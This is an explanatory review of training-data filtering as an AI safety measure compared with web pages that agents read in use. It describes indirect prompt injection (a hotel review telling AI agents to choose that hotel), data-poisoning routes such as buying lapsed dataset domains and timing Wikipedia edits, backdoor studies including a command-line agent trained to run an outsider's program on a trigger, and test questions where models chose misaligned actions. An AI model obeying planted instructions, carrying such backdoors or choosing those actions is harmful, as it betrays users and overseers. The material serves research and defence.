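# Training-data curation as a safety measure when AI agents read the live web

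## Two ways text reaches a model: training data and pages read in use

A language model is a program that continues and answers text. Most of what it can do comes from the documents its developer trained it on, so developers use training-data curation, the selection of those documents, as a safety measure. They remove documents that would teach a model how to make weapons, add examples of the conduct they want, and try to keep out text planted to corrupt the model.

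Many models now also read web pages while in use. To handle a user's request, the software around the model opens a page and adds its text to the model's input alongside the request. The developer never saw the page and may not know it exists. Curation took place months earlier and covered different text.

### Text that becomes weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first gather text from across the internet, clean it, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. They then pretrain the model, which is a neural network made of simple computing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The network takes in a stretch of text and predicts what follows. When the prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation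 more likely next time. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a very large file of weights, which stores whatever the model learned from the text.

Post-training is shorter and more targeted than pre-training. Developers train the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). This stage turns the model into an assistant and trains it to decline certain requests.

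A trained model without web access plans a trip using only the information about geography, transport and food stored in its weights during training. If a hotel closed last month, that information isn't in the weights. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes this kind of knowledge as stable and as requiring immense computation to acquire.

### Text that stays in the context

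The context is all the text a model takes as input while it answers: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any pages the software has fetched. A model can learn new patterns from it. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes this in-context learning as the ability to learn from examples in the prompt without updating the weights, even when training never covered the pattern. For example, a model shown five hotels with a traveller's verdict on each may judge a sixth by the same taste, but it loses that taste once the context is cleared.

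In retrieval, a search component finds outside documents that match the user's question and adds them to the model's context, and the model uses them to answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its glossary that this changes a system's knowledge without retraining.

An agent repeats the operation many times, using tools that may include a browser, email, a calendar or a command line. The model writes an action, such as a search or a click, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next action. Text the model reads at one step can therefore determine what it does at the next.

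Inside the model, learned knowledge and fetched text meet. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard picture for transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Each position in the text carries a running list of numbers, h, and every layer adds to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule is:

h(new) = h(old) + attention(h(old)) + MLP(h(old) + attention(h(old)))

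Attention mainly moves information from one position in the text to another, so it can carry a price from a fetched page to where the model is writing its answer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks often supply facts from training, such as which city the Louvre is in. This split is rough, and the model adds the outputs of both together.

### An agent compares hotels

Hotel booking is a common example in this research. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test suite for agents, has a travel setting with 28 tools, where tasks include reserving the cheapest top-rated hotel in London. *AutoDojo* (2026) still lists the hotel tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel room in Paris, rated above 4 and under 200 euros a night, and to add a calendar reminder to book it. The agent searches, opens three pages and compares them.

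The first page gives tonight's rate and a notice that the lift is out of order. No training run could have supplied either, and this is the reason for letting the agent browse at all. (The same mechanism works for any subject, including one that a developer has taken care to remove from the training data.)

On the second page, the owner has inflated the rating and paid for the reviews. The agent may do exactly what the user asked, compare the numbers correctly and still recommend a bad hotel.

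The third page has a review containing a passage that tells AI agents to choose this hotel whatever the user's criteria. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a nearly identical case with an apartment listing, and mentions theft of card details as a worse outcome. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that an agent will read so that the agent follows them instead of its user. It is called "indirect" because the attacker is not the person typing to the model. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source, here the hotel reviewer, that the agent consults but that has no authority to direct it. People keep those roles apart without much thought, but a language model has no built-in line between information and instruction,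 as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

Sources use the term "prompt injection" slightly differently. OpenAI's examples include misleading content as well as hidden commands, while NIST and the security researchers mostly mean instructions. The narrower sense is more useful here because the inflated rating on the second page contains no command, so a defence that removed every instruction from web pages would not remove it.

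A hotel owner could also target the training data by publishing glowing text about the hotel on many sites, in the hope that a developer will collect it and next year's model will favour the hotel even without browsing the web. Planting text in a training corpus to change how the trained model behaves is called data poisoning. If the planted text teaches a behaviour that appears only with a certain cue, such as an odd phrase in the user's question, the result is a backdoor, and the cue is its trigger. A backdoored model can pass every ordinary test because those tests don't contain the trigger.

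### What developers use curation for

Removing toxic material from the data is probably the oldest goal of safety curation. Current work has three more specific goals, which depend on the training data in different ways.

One purpose of filtering training data is to withhold dangerous knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, applied this to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a small language model as a classifier to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness, dropped those above a threshold, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Setting the threshold takes judgement, because a strict one also removes ordinary chemistry and biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies filtering to biological threats in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and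 retrain. Filtering is attractive because a model taught only to refuse still has the knowledge, which a clever prompt or some retraining may bring out. Removing the material before training leaves much less to bring out, unless someone gives the model that material later.

Curation can also shape how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn how to act as an AI assistant from the many discussions of AI on the web, which range from films with murderous computers to research papers on deceptive systems. The study trained otherwise matched models on data with such text removed, or with invented documents added in which AI systems behave well or badly. Curation includes adding text as well as removing it, and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) divides safety work in pretraining into filtering and augmentation.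 *Safety Pretraining* (2025) grades documents by degree of harm and tunes its filters to keep factual material on sensitive subjects.

The remaining purpose of filtering is to keep out planted text. A filter can recognize a document on nerve agents by its subject, but a poisoned document may be about an ordinary subject such as hotels. NIST warns that poisoned samples in a large corpus may be very difficult to find, and recommends an integrity check alongside filtering. The publisher of a dataset also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, and whoever downloads the data checks that it still matches the fingerprint.

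A given developer may do less than the research describes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data, and leaves detection aimed at individual harms to future work. Most of the safety training it describes comes after pretraining, from a second model that the developers trained on safety data and merged with the main one.

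### The two routes compared

| | Training data | Pages read in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the text | The developer | The search engine, the agent and the user's task |
| When someone can inspect it | Before training starts | While the agent is working |
| Whether it can change afterwards | No, once the developer has its own copy | Yes, at any time |
| How long its effect lasts | For the life of the model, unless later training alters it | Until the software clears the context, or longer if the agent keeps notes |
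| How many users one bad document reaches | Potentially everyone who uses the model | Those whose agents open the page |

The table simplifies both cases. "The developer chooses" means choosing sources and filters; nobody reads trillions of words, so a program makes nearly all the individual decisions. One organisation is still responsible for the result, while several may be responsible for the text on a live page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who can put text on a page into site operators, outside contributors and commenters. On a booking site, these are the company that runs the site, the hotel that writes its own listing, and any guest with an account.

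Developers have much more time to check training data than to check pages read in use. A developer that doubts its filter can run another one, look at samples of what it removed, and delay training until the result is satisfactory. A check on a live page has to finish while a user waits. For live use, OpenAI describes automated monitors for injected instructions, requests that the user approve certain links, and a pause for confirmation before a purchase. A page that the developer never vetted may therefore still get some inspection, but a much hastier one than the training data got.

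Training data can also change, but only before developers download it. Some datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, and NIST points out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The fingerprint check detects such changes. It wouldn't help an agent reading a hotel page, because the price is supposed to change and the check would fail at every update. Khodayari and colleagues also mention techniques, not yet widely used, that let a site hide or alter content for automated visitors. A user who opens the same address to check the agent's work may then see a different page.

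Because the context is short-lived, a bad page usually does no lasting damage to the model. But *AgentSys* (2026) stresses that text entering an agent's working memory at one step of a task is still there at later steps, when the agent may have moved from reading reviews to sending email. An agent that saves notes between sessions could also carry the text into later sessions.

Reach is the hardest row to settle. NIST observes that many products are built on a small number of base models, so a flaw in one base model can appear in every product that uses it. A successful poisoning therefore has very broad reach. But a single document is a tiny share of a training corpus and may have no effect, whereas a model reads a page in its context directly. *AgentSys* also notes that an attacker who seeds the same instructions across many pages can reach many agents without any contact with their users.

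Both routes also draw on the public web. A page that an agent opens today may be in the next crawl that a developer turns into training data, and the developer can filter it then.

### The kinds of evidence

No single experiment covers the whole path from a filtered corpus to an agent reading the live web. Experiments that train models differing only in their data come closest to isolating the effect of curation, because any difference between the models beyond chance must come from the data. A closed-book test, with only the question in the context, shows what is stored in the weights. In poisoning studies, researchers instead plant text in the training data and measure how much it takes to change the model, and whether later safety training removes the change.

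In theoretical work, the question is whether controlling training data could guarantee anything about text the model reads later. Retrieval experiments test a related question on actual systems by holding the model fixed and varying the pages. For instance, some repeat a closed-book test as an open-book one, with a passage that contains the answer. Others compare the refusal rate, the share of harmful or biased requests that the model declines, with and without retrieved documents.

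Web surveys count text on real pages that is addressed to AI systems. This count measures exposure rather than harm, because an agent may read an instruction and carry on with its task. Researchers measure harm with attack tests, which place an agent in a mock inbox or travel site and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. That rate depends heavily on the attacker's effort, and especially on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. Incident reports involve real products and users but give no rate, because nobody counts the attempts that failed unnoticed.

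Researchers are looking for a remedy in two areas, content isolation and provenance. Content isolation lets an agent use a page as information while limiting what the page can make it do. A fair test of such a design reports both the attacks the agent resists and the ordinary tasks it still completes, because an agent that ignored all web text would resist every attack in that text but couldn't search the web for a hotel. Provenance records show where a text came from, who published it and whether it has since changed. They could help distinguish a hotel's own page from an imitation, though the hotel's page may still contain false information, for example about its lift.

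## Training experiments: what filtering the data achieves

Comparing a model trained on filtered data with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data requires training both from scratch. This is expensive, so few teams have done it, and mostly with models far smaller than commercial ones.

The most thorough attempt is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI (an open-source research group) and the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested whether filtering could keep an open-weight model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon, and whether that knowledge would stay missing if others retrained the model.

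### A keyword list and a classifier

Running a good classifier over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computing, so the team first ran a keyword search. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the worrying areas of biology. A program then searched the corpus for those terms and approved any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, without further checks. The rest went to the classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell the dangerous subject from ordinary biology. A hospital leaflet that mentions pathogens four times would be flagged by the keyword search, but the classifier should let it through. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model.

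The team's "strong" filter doesn't use the classifier. It dropped every document that the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final phase on higher-quality text. Because the filter only matched words, the 8.42% probably includes a good deal of harmless biology. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase only, and removed 4.96% there. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its targets with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it removed was harmless.

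Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Filtering shortens a corpus, so the models given filtered data were trained twice on a small part of their text to keep the token totals equal.

The exam was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that subject experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the published exam, against 25% for guessing, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, in which they gave the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it assigned. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second version. The team observed no loss on general knowledge outside biology, everyday reasoning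 or reading comprehension.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

Next, the team simulated an attack by training the models further on 305 million tokens of biology text. This took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

One of these, circuit breaking, was the strongest competing method in the comparison. It trains small add-on weights so that text on a forbidden subject produces scrambled activity inside the network instead of the activity that normally leads to an answer. A second training goal keeps the network's activity on other subjects unchanged.

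On the unmodified models, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, and on some tests better. But even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, while the same retraining left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove a circuit-breaking safeguard without meaning to.

The team concedes that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more for very little money, so ten thousand steps is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training text is harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. The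 protection therefore depends largely on how hard it is to obtain the text that the filter removed.

The team also tried to teach the model falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the rewritten versions into the data for the final phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and retraining on the false documents often raised the biology scores. The team suspects that even wrong biology familiarized the model with the subject's vocabulary, which helped it guess.

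### The same questions with the answer on the page

An attacker who can give a model the text filtered out of its training data doesn't need to retrain it. To test this, the team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, write a multiple-choice question from each. The questions had to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial for one who had the abstract. The team tested every model closed-book, then open-book with the abstract in its context.

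Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts about biology but left the general skill of finding an answer in a paragraph, which a model can learn from text on any subject.

Circuit breaking did block the open-book answers, because it disrupts the forbidden subject whenever it comes up, including in text the model has just been given. But no combination of defences worked when the team retrained the models before giving them the abstracts. This is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, since retraining removes the only defence that covered the context. If a developer keeps its weights private, users cannot alter the model unless the developer sells retraining as a service, so filtering and circuit breaking together might work.

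The test was easier than browsing the web because every passage contained the answer. An agent on the web must first find the right page, recognise it, and perhaps combine it with others. The team adds that someone with a search tool can read the page without any model, so the model's extra help may be small. They also suggest that a company could use the effect by selling one filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a restricted library only for customers it trusts, such as vaccine laboratories.

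### Why a drop of 2.9 points counts as a third

Anthropic's filtering study, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2025, has a result that looks much smaller. On WMDP questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the filtered model scored 30.8% and the unfiltered one 33.7%. The company describes this as a 33% reduction. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, only the part of a score above 25 counts as knowledge:

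(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's lead over guessing was 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Correcting for chance is reasonable, but the unfiltered model had very little of the tested knowledge, so the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score is enough to move the 33% by several points either way. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

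Chen and colleagues also tested six kinds of classifier on documents that a model had written for the purpose. They scored each by F1, which combines how much a classifier catches with how often its flags are correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, did best with 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94, and only the smaller one needed little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. The researchers then used the larger model to check what the smaller one had flagged, but with this combined filter the weapons score rose slightly. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the classifier test. A filter's score on a test set may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the trained model.

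A document may also be mostly harmless, but a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or drop all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of related biology. For example, an article on genetically modified crops might include two sentences about a hepatitis vaccine. In one version of the method, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, and in a stricter version, a blank marker replaces them. The study used models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

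Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown, based on how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's error in predicting medical text. For the largest model, with the stricter version, this was about one 7,000th of the computing they had used, compared with about one 30th when filtering by document. These ratios are hard to compare with Anthropic's 33%, because each further improvement in prediction takes far more computing than the last, so a moderate difference in error can correspond to a very large difference in computing.

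The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and they did slightly worse in biology. Their free-form answers were often fluent but nonsensical. For example, one began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

After refusal training, the model that had never learned from medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary questions. This result was less expected, because a model might seem to need some medical knowledge to recognise a medical question and decline it. The model with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

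### Larger models: a wider gap and cheaper relearning

Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same for models trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters.

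A rule that accounts for the widening gap comes from chess. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of games but switched off learning from some or all of the moves that answer a check. Suppose a model learns from a fraction f of those moves. The odds that it prefers a legal escape to a move that leaves the king in danger are then roughly a weighted average:

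odds(f) = f × odds(all) + (1 − f) × odds(none)

odds(all) is the odds for a model that learned from every reply to check, and odds(none) is the odds for one that learned from no such reply. All the models are equally good at the rest of the game. The second term is the part of the skill that comes from chess in general. odds(none) was about 13% of odds(all) at an early stage and a little over 1% in much better models, so general chess made up less and less of the difference. The rule also worked unchanged for the capitals of countries in a 7-billion-parameter language model, but it needed adjustable constants for most of the other skills in the study.

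The same general ability lets a model learn a missing skill later from little data. When Marosi and Antal resumed training, their most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the training text that a new model would need to reach the same level, or 3% to 7.5% counting a warm-up period. A made-up rule of equal difficulty took between 2.4 and 16 times as long to learn, so the models must have relied largely on what they had already learned about real chess. A 7-billion-parameter model similarly caught up on Rust, a programming language that a filter had almost removed from its corpus. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that better models need less data to regain it.

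An attack longer than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* might well have succeeded. That attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. By Marosi and Antal's account, Rathi and Radford's filtered models caught up with the unfiltered ones after retraining on less than 0.2% as many tokens as they had seen in pretraining. The comparison is loose because the subjects and measures differ.

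Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the corpus and also pushed the weights away from medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up as it did after filtering alone.

### Knowledge in a removable module

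Filtering produces one model with one fixed gap. A company that wants a version with virology for hospitals and one without it for the public would have to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get both from a single training run with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They add a small extra block for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network:

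output = core(h) + m₁ × virology(h) + m₂ × cybersecurity(h) + …

Here h is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Virology text always updates the virology module, but only some of it (about half, in the main experiment) also updates the shared weights. Most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module, which the developer can delete after training. With four sensitive subjects, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model.

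In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. Brief retraining restored only slightly more knowledge of that subject than it did in a filtered model.

GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers hid half of the subject labels. They measured how well each model could still predict text on the removed subjects by the share of training compute an ordinary model would need to match it. That share was 85% for filtering and 60% for GRAM. A filter treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the whole network learns from it. In GRAM, the virology module already responds to such text and seems to absorb much of the information. This tolerance of missing labels may be GRAM's main attraction, because no developer has perfect labels for a web-sized corpus.

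Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an account of the same work, calls the results preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure that it ever will. The researchers measured how well the models predict text, not how well they do real tasks. Some dangerous skills may be too mixed up with useful ones for any method to separate. If a model without its virology module resembles a filtered one, it should be able to read a virology paper about as well as the filtered model can.

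### Filtering for conduct

Tice and colleagues used four models of 6.9 billion parameters to test whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. They removed such text from one model's data with a keyword list, which flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents. For two of the models, about 1% of the data consisted of invented documents about well-behaved or misbehaving AI, in forms such as news stories, research papers and film plots.

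The exam had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. To check whether the models had learned more than the particular scenarios, about a third of the questions covered material the researchers had written no documents about. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, meaning the model chose the action its developers wouldn't want.

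| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering alone lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, but adding good examples helped much more. Adding examples also spares the developer from finding and removing nearly a tenth of the corpus. The rise to 51% is weaker evidence because there was no rise on the held-out questions. Adding documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, and average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

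Much of the difference remained after post-training. All four models went through the same safety and chat training, and the researchers then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct a behaviour that was common in the model's earlier training data.

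*Deep Ignorance* reviews two studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. It suggests that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but works poorly for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The 31% result shows that filtering can shift a tendency somewhat, at least before post-training.

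These questions are short and self-contained. None of them tests the model in the middle of a task, with a web page containing instructions to do something else, so the 9% doesn't predict how an agent would behave in that situation.

### What developers disclose about their own filtering

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories do some basic filtering as part of their safety work. *Beyond Data Filtering* names OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among them. Few other details are public. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* reviewed several developers' statements about their filtering and found none that explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how well the filtering had measurably worked.

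The situation had barely improved a year later. Casper and colleagues complain that the documents published with new models often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power it used to do so. They mention a test that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filters aimed at similar biology content worked elsewhere, so details of the method may explain the failure, but nobody can compare the methods precisely without figures from developers.

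The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which Reflection AI published for its first open-weight model, is fairly typical. It does not state how much material the company removed, and it does not mention removing any text on biological or chemical weapons, the subject of most of the experiments above.

### From exam questions to an agent with a search engine

All the filtering results come from tests that stand in for the real danger. WMDP measures factual knowledge related to weapons, and other studies used medicine, chess or a programming language. A model may be more or less useful to someone doing laboratory work than its score on a multiple-choice exam suggests.

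The models are also small and were trained on little data by current standards. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no chat training and could do little more than answer single questions. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend in favour of filtering could reverse at larger sizes. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool puts in its context.

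The obvious experiment is to give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and the same long, realistic task. Casper and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. They knew of no one who had tried it with large models, and no later study seems to have done so. They expect the filtered model to do worse, because human experts know what to search for and which results to distrust, and so find answers on the web more effectively than novices. If they are right, filtering would still offer some protection when a model has web access, though how much is unknown.

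Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may also make a model easier to monitor. A model that has to work a subject out from web pages will probably do much of its reasoning in writing before it answers, where a monitoring program can read it, whereas a model with the facts in its weights could simply give the answer.

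## Poisoning studies: planted web text in training data

The filters in the experiments above looked for text on a known subject, but planted text can be about anything, and anyone can post it on sites that accept public contributions. Developers collect much of their training data from such sites, so models were being trained on text from strangers before agents could browse the web.

### Lapsed domains and timed edits

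Early researchers on data poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get anything into a well-known dataset. They found two cheap ways to do it.

One poisoning method was to buy domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses and change the content they host. NIST warns about this risk. Many large image datasets are lists of addresses because distributing the images themselves would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. People may download the images years later, when some of the domain names have lapsed and are for sale.

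Carlini and colleagues looked up the prices of lapsed domains in ten datasets. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million images each. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of its images were already on lapsed domains the day it was released.

The team bought a few of the domains to see whether anyone still downloaded the lists. They logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, and answered every request with an error message instead of a picture. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the team's intended wrong label in 60% of trials.

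The second weakness concerns Wikipedia, which developers train on using periodic copies rather than the live site. Volunteers remove most vandalism fairly quickly, but any that is copied before they remove it stays in that copy permanently. Wikipedia copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed an edit to go in just before an article was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could have worked for 6.5% of English articles, and for as many as 25.3% in one of the other languages. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would have kept the actual numbers well below that. The team made no edits and based its estimates on the public record of past ones.

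The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and six now come with a cryptographic fingerprint of each image. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or holding a copy back until editors have had time to review it, but they report no change there. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints.

Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the lapsed-domain trick, and found none.

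### From 250 documents to 0.00016% of the corpus

Earlier studies of how much planted text an attack needs usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could write and place.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a certain cue, a backdoor that was harmless in itself. 250 documents were enough for the backdoor to work at every model size, but 100 were not.

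The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the data for a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens. Their share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, yet the backdoor worked about equally well. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models are trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but also learn more from each example. The two effects may roughly cancel out.

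An attack that needs a fixed number of documents is much harder to defend against than one that needs a fixed percentage of the corpus. If the attack needed 0.1% of 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to place about 155,000 documents of this length, and twice as many if the developer doubled the corpus. If 250 documents are enough at any size, a bigger corpus gives no protection, and it draws on more sites where someone could plant them. Filters also have to be better, because an attacker who expects a filter to remove 99% of planted documents can plant 25,000 and still have 250 left.

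The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other experiments. In one, the team taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German on a cue. More training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In the other, the team poisoned the fine-tuning data so that a chat model would comply with harmful requests when the cue was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference to the attack's success.

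In at least one fine-tuning attack, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked just as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so a fixed-count rule can't hold for every kind of planted behaviour.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

An agent with a backdoor could do more damage than a model that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer's command line. They trained it first on worked examples, then on preferred answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could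 mark. The poison was meant to make the agent run an outsider's program on the user's machine.

The study compared two kinds of cue. One was ordinary text that certain users would include in their requests anyway. The other was a rare string that nobody would type by accident, so the attacker has to plant it where the agent will read it. The table gives the attack success rate after all post-training.

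| Parameters | Natural cue, at least once in 32 tries | Natural cue, single try | Rare cue, at least once in 32 tries | Rare cue, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The study's headline figures, 92.7% and 10.5%, are the shares of requests on which the agent misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a popular agent will meet the cue many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a user making one request, the lower single-attempt figures are the relevant ones, and 50.9% is still alarming. Each figure is an average of three training runs, which varied widely. For the rare cue in the largest model, the runs ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

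Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the natural cue in the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before post-training it averaged only 30.2%, apparently because the model did not learn the format agents use to give commands until the first stage.

Ordinary testing would have missed the planted command. The post-trained models never produced it on a standard set of command-line requests without the cue, and after pretraining the poisoned models scored within a point of unpoisoned ones on general ability. Hu and colleagues also tried two styles of poisoned document, and the one that gave a filter less to recognise was more effective.

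### Why 250 documents did nothing here

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare cue, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 0.8% and 2,500 gave 1.4%, again counting any success in 32 tries. Using fewer documents is unlikely to have worked better, and each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is probably chance. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 documents in a smaller corpus reached 20.8%. All five runs with 250 documents, which together covered all three model sizes and both cues, gave 0%.

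Document length explains part of the apparent contradiction with the 250-document result. The figures in Hu and colleagues imply about 200 tokens per document, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. Their 2,500 documents therefore contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed. Despite the similar amounts of poisoned text, the backdoor in Souly and colleagues worked reliably, while the one in Hu and colleagues hardly worked at all.

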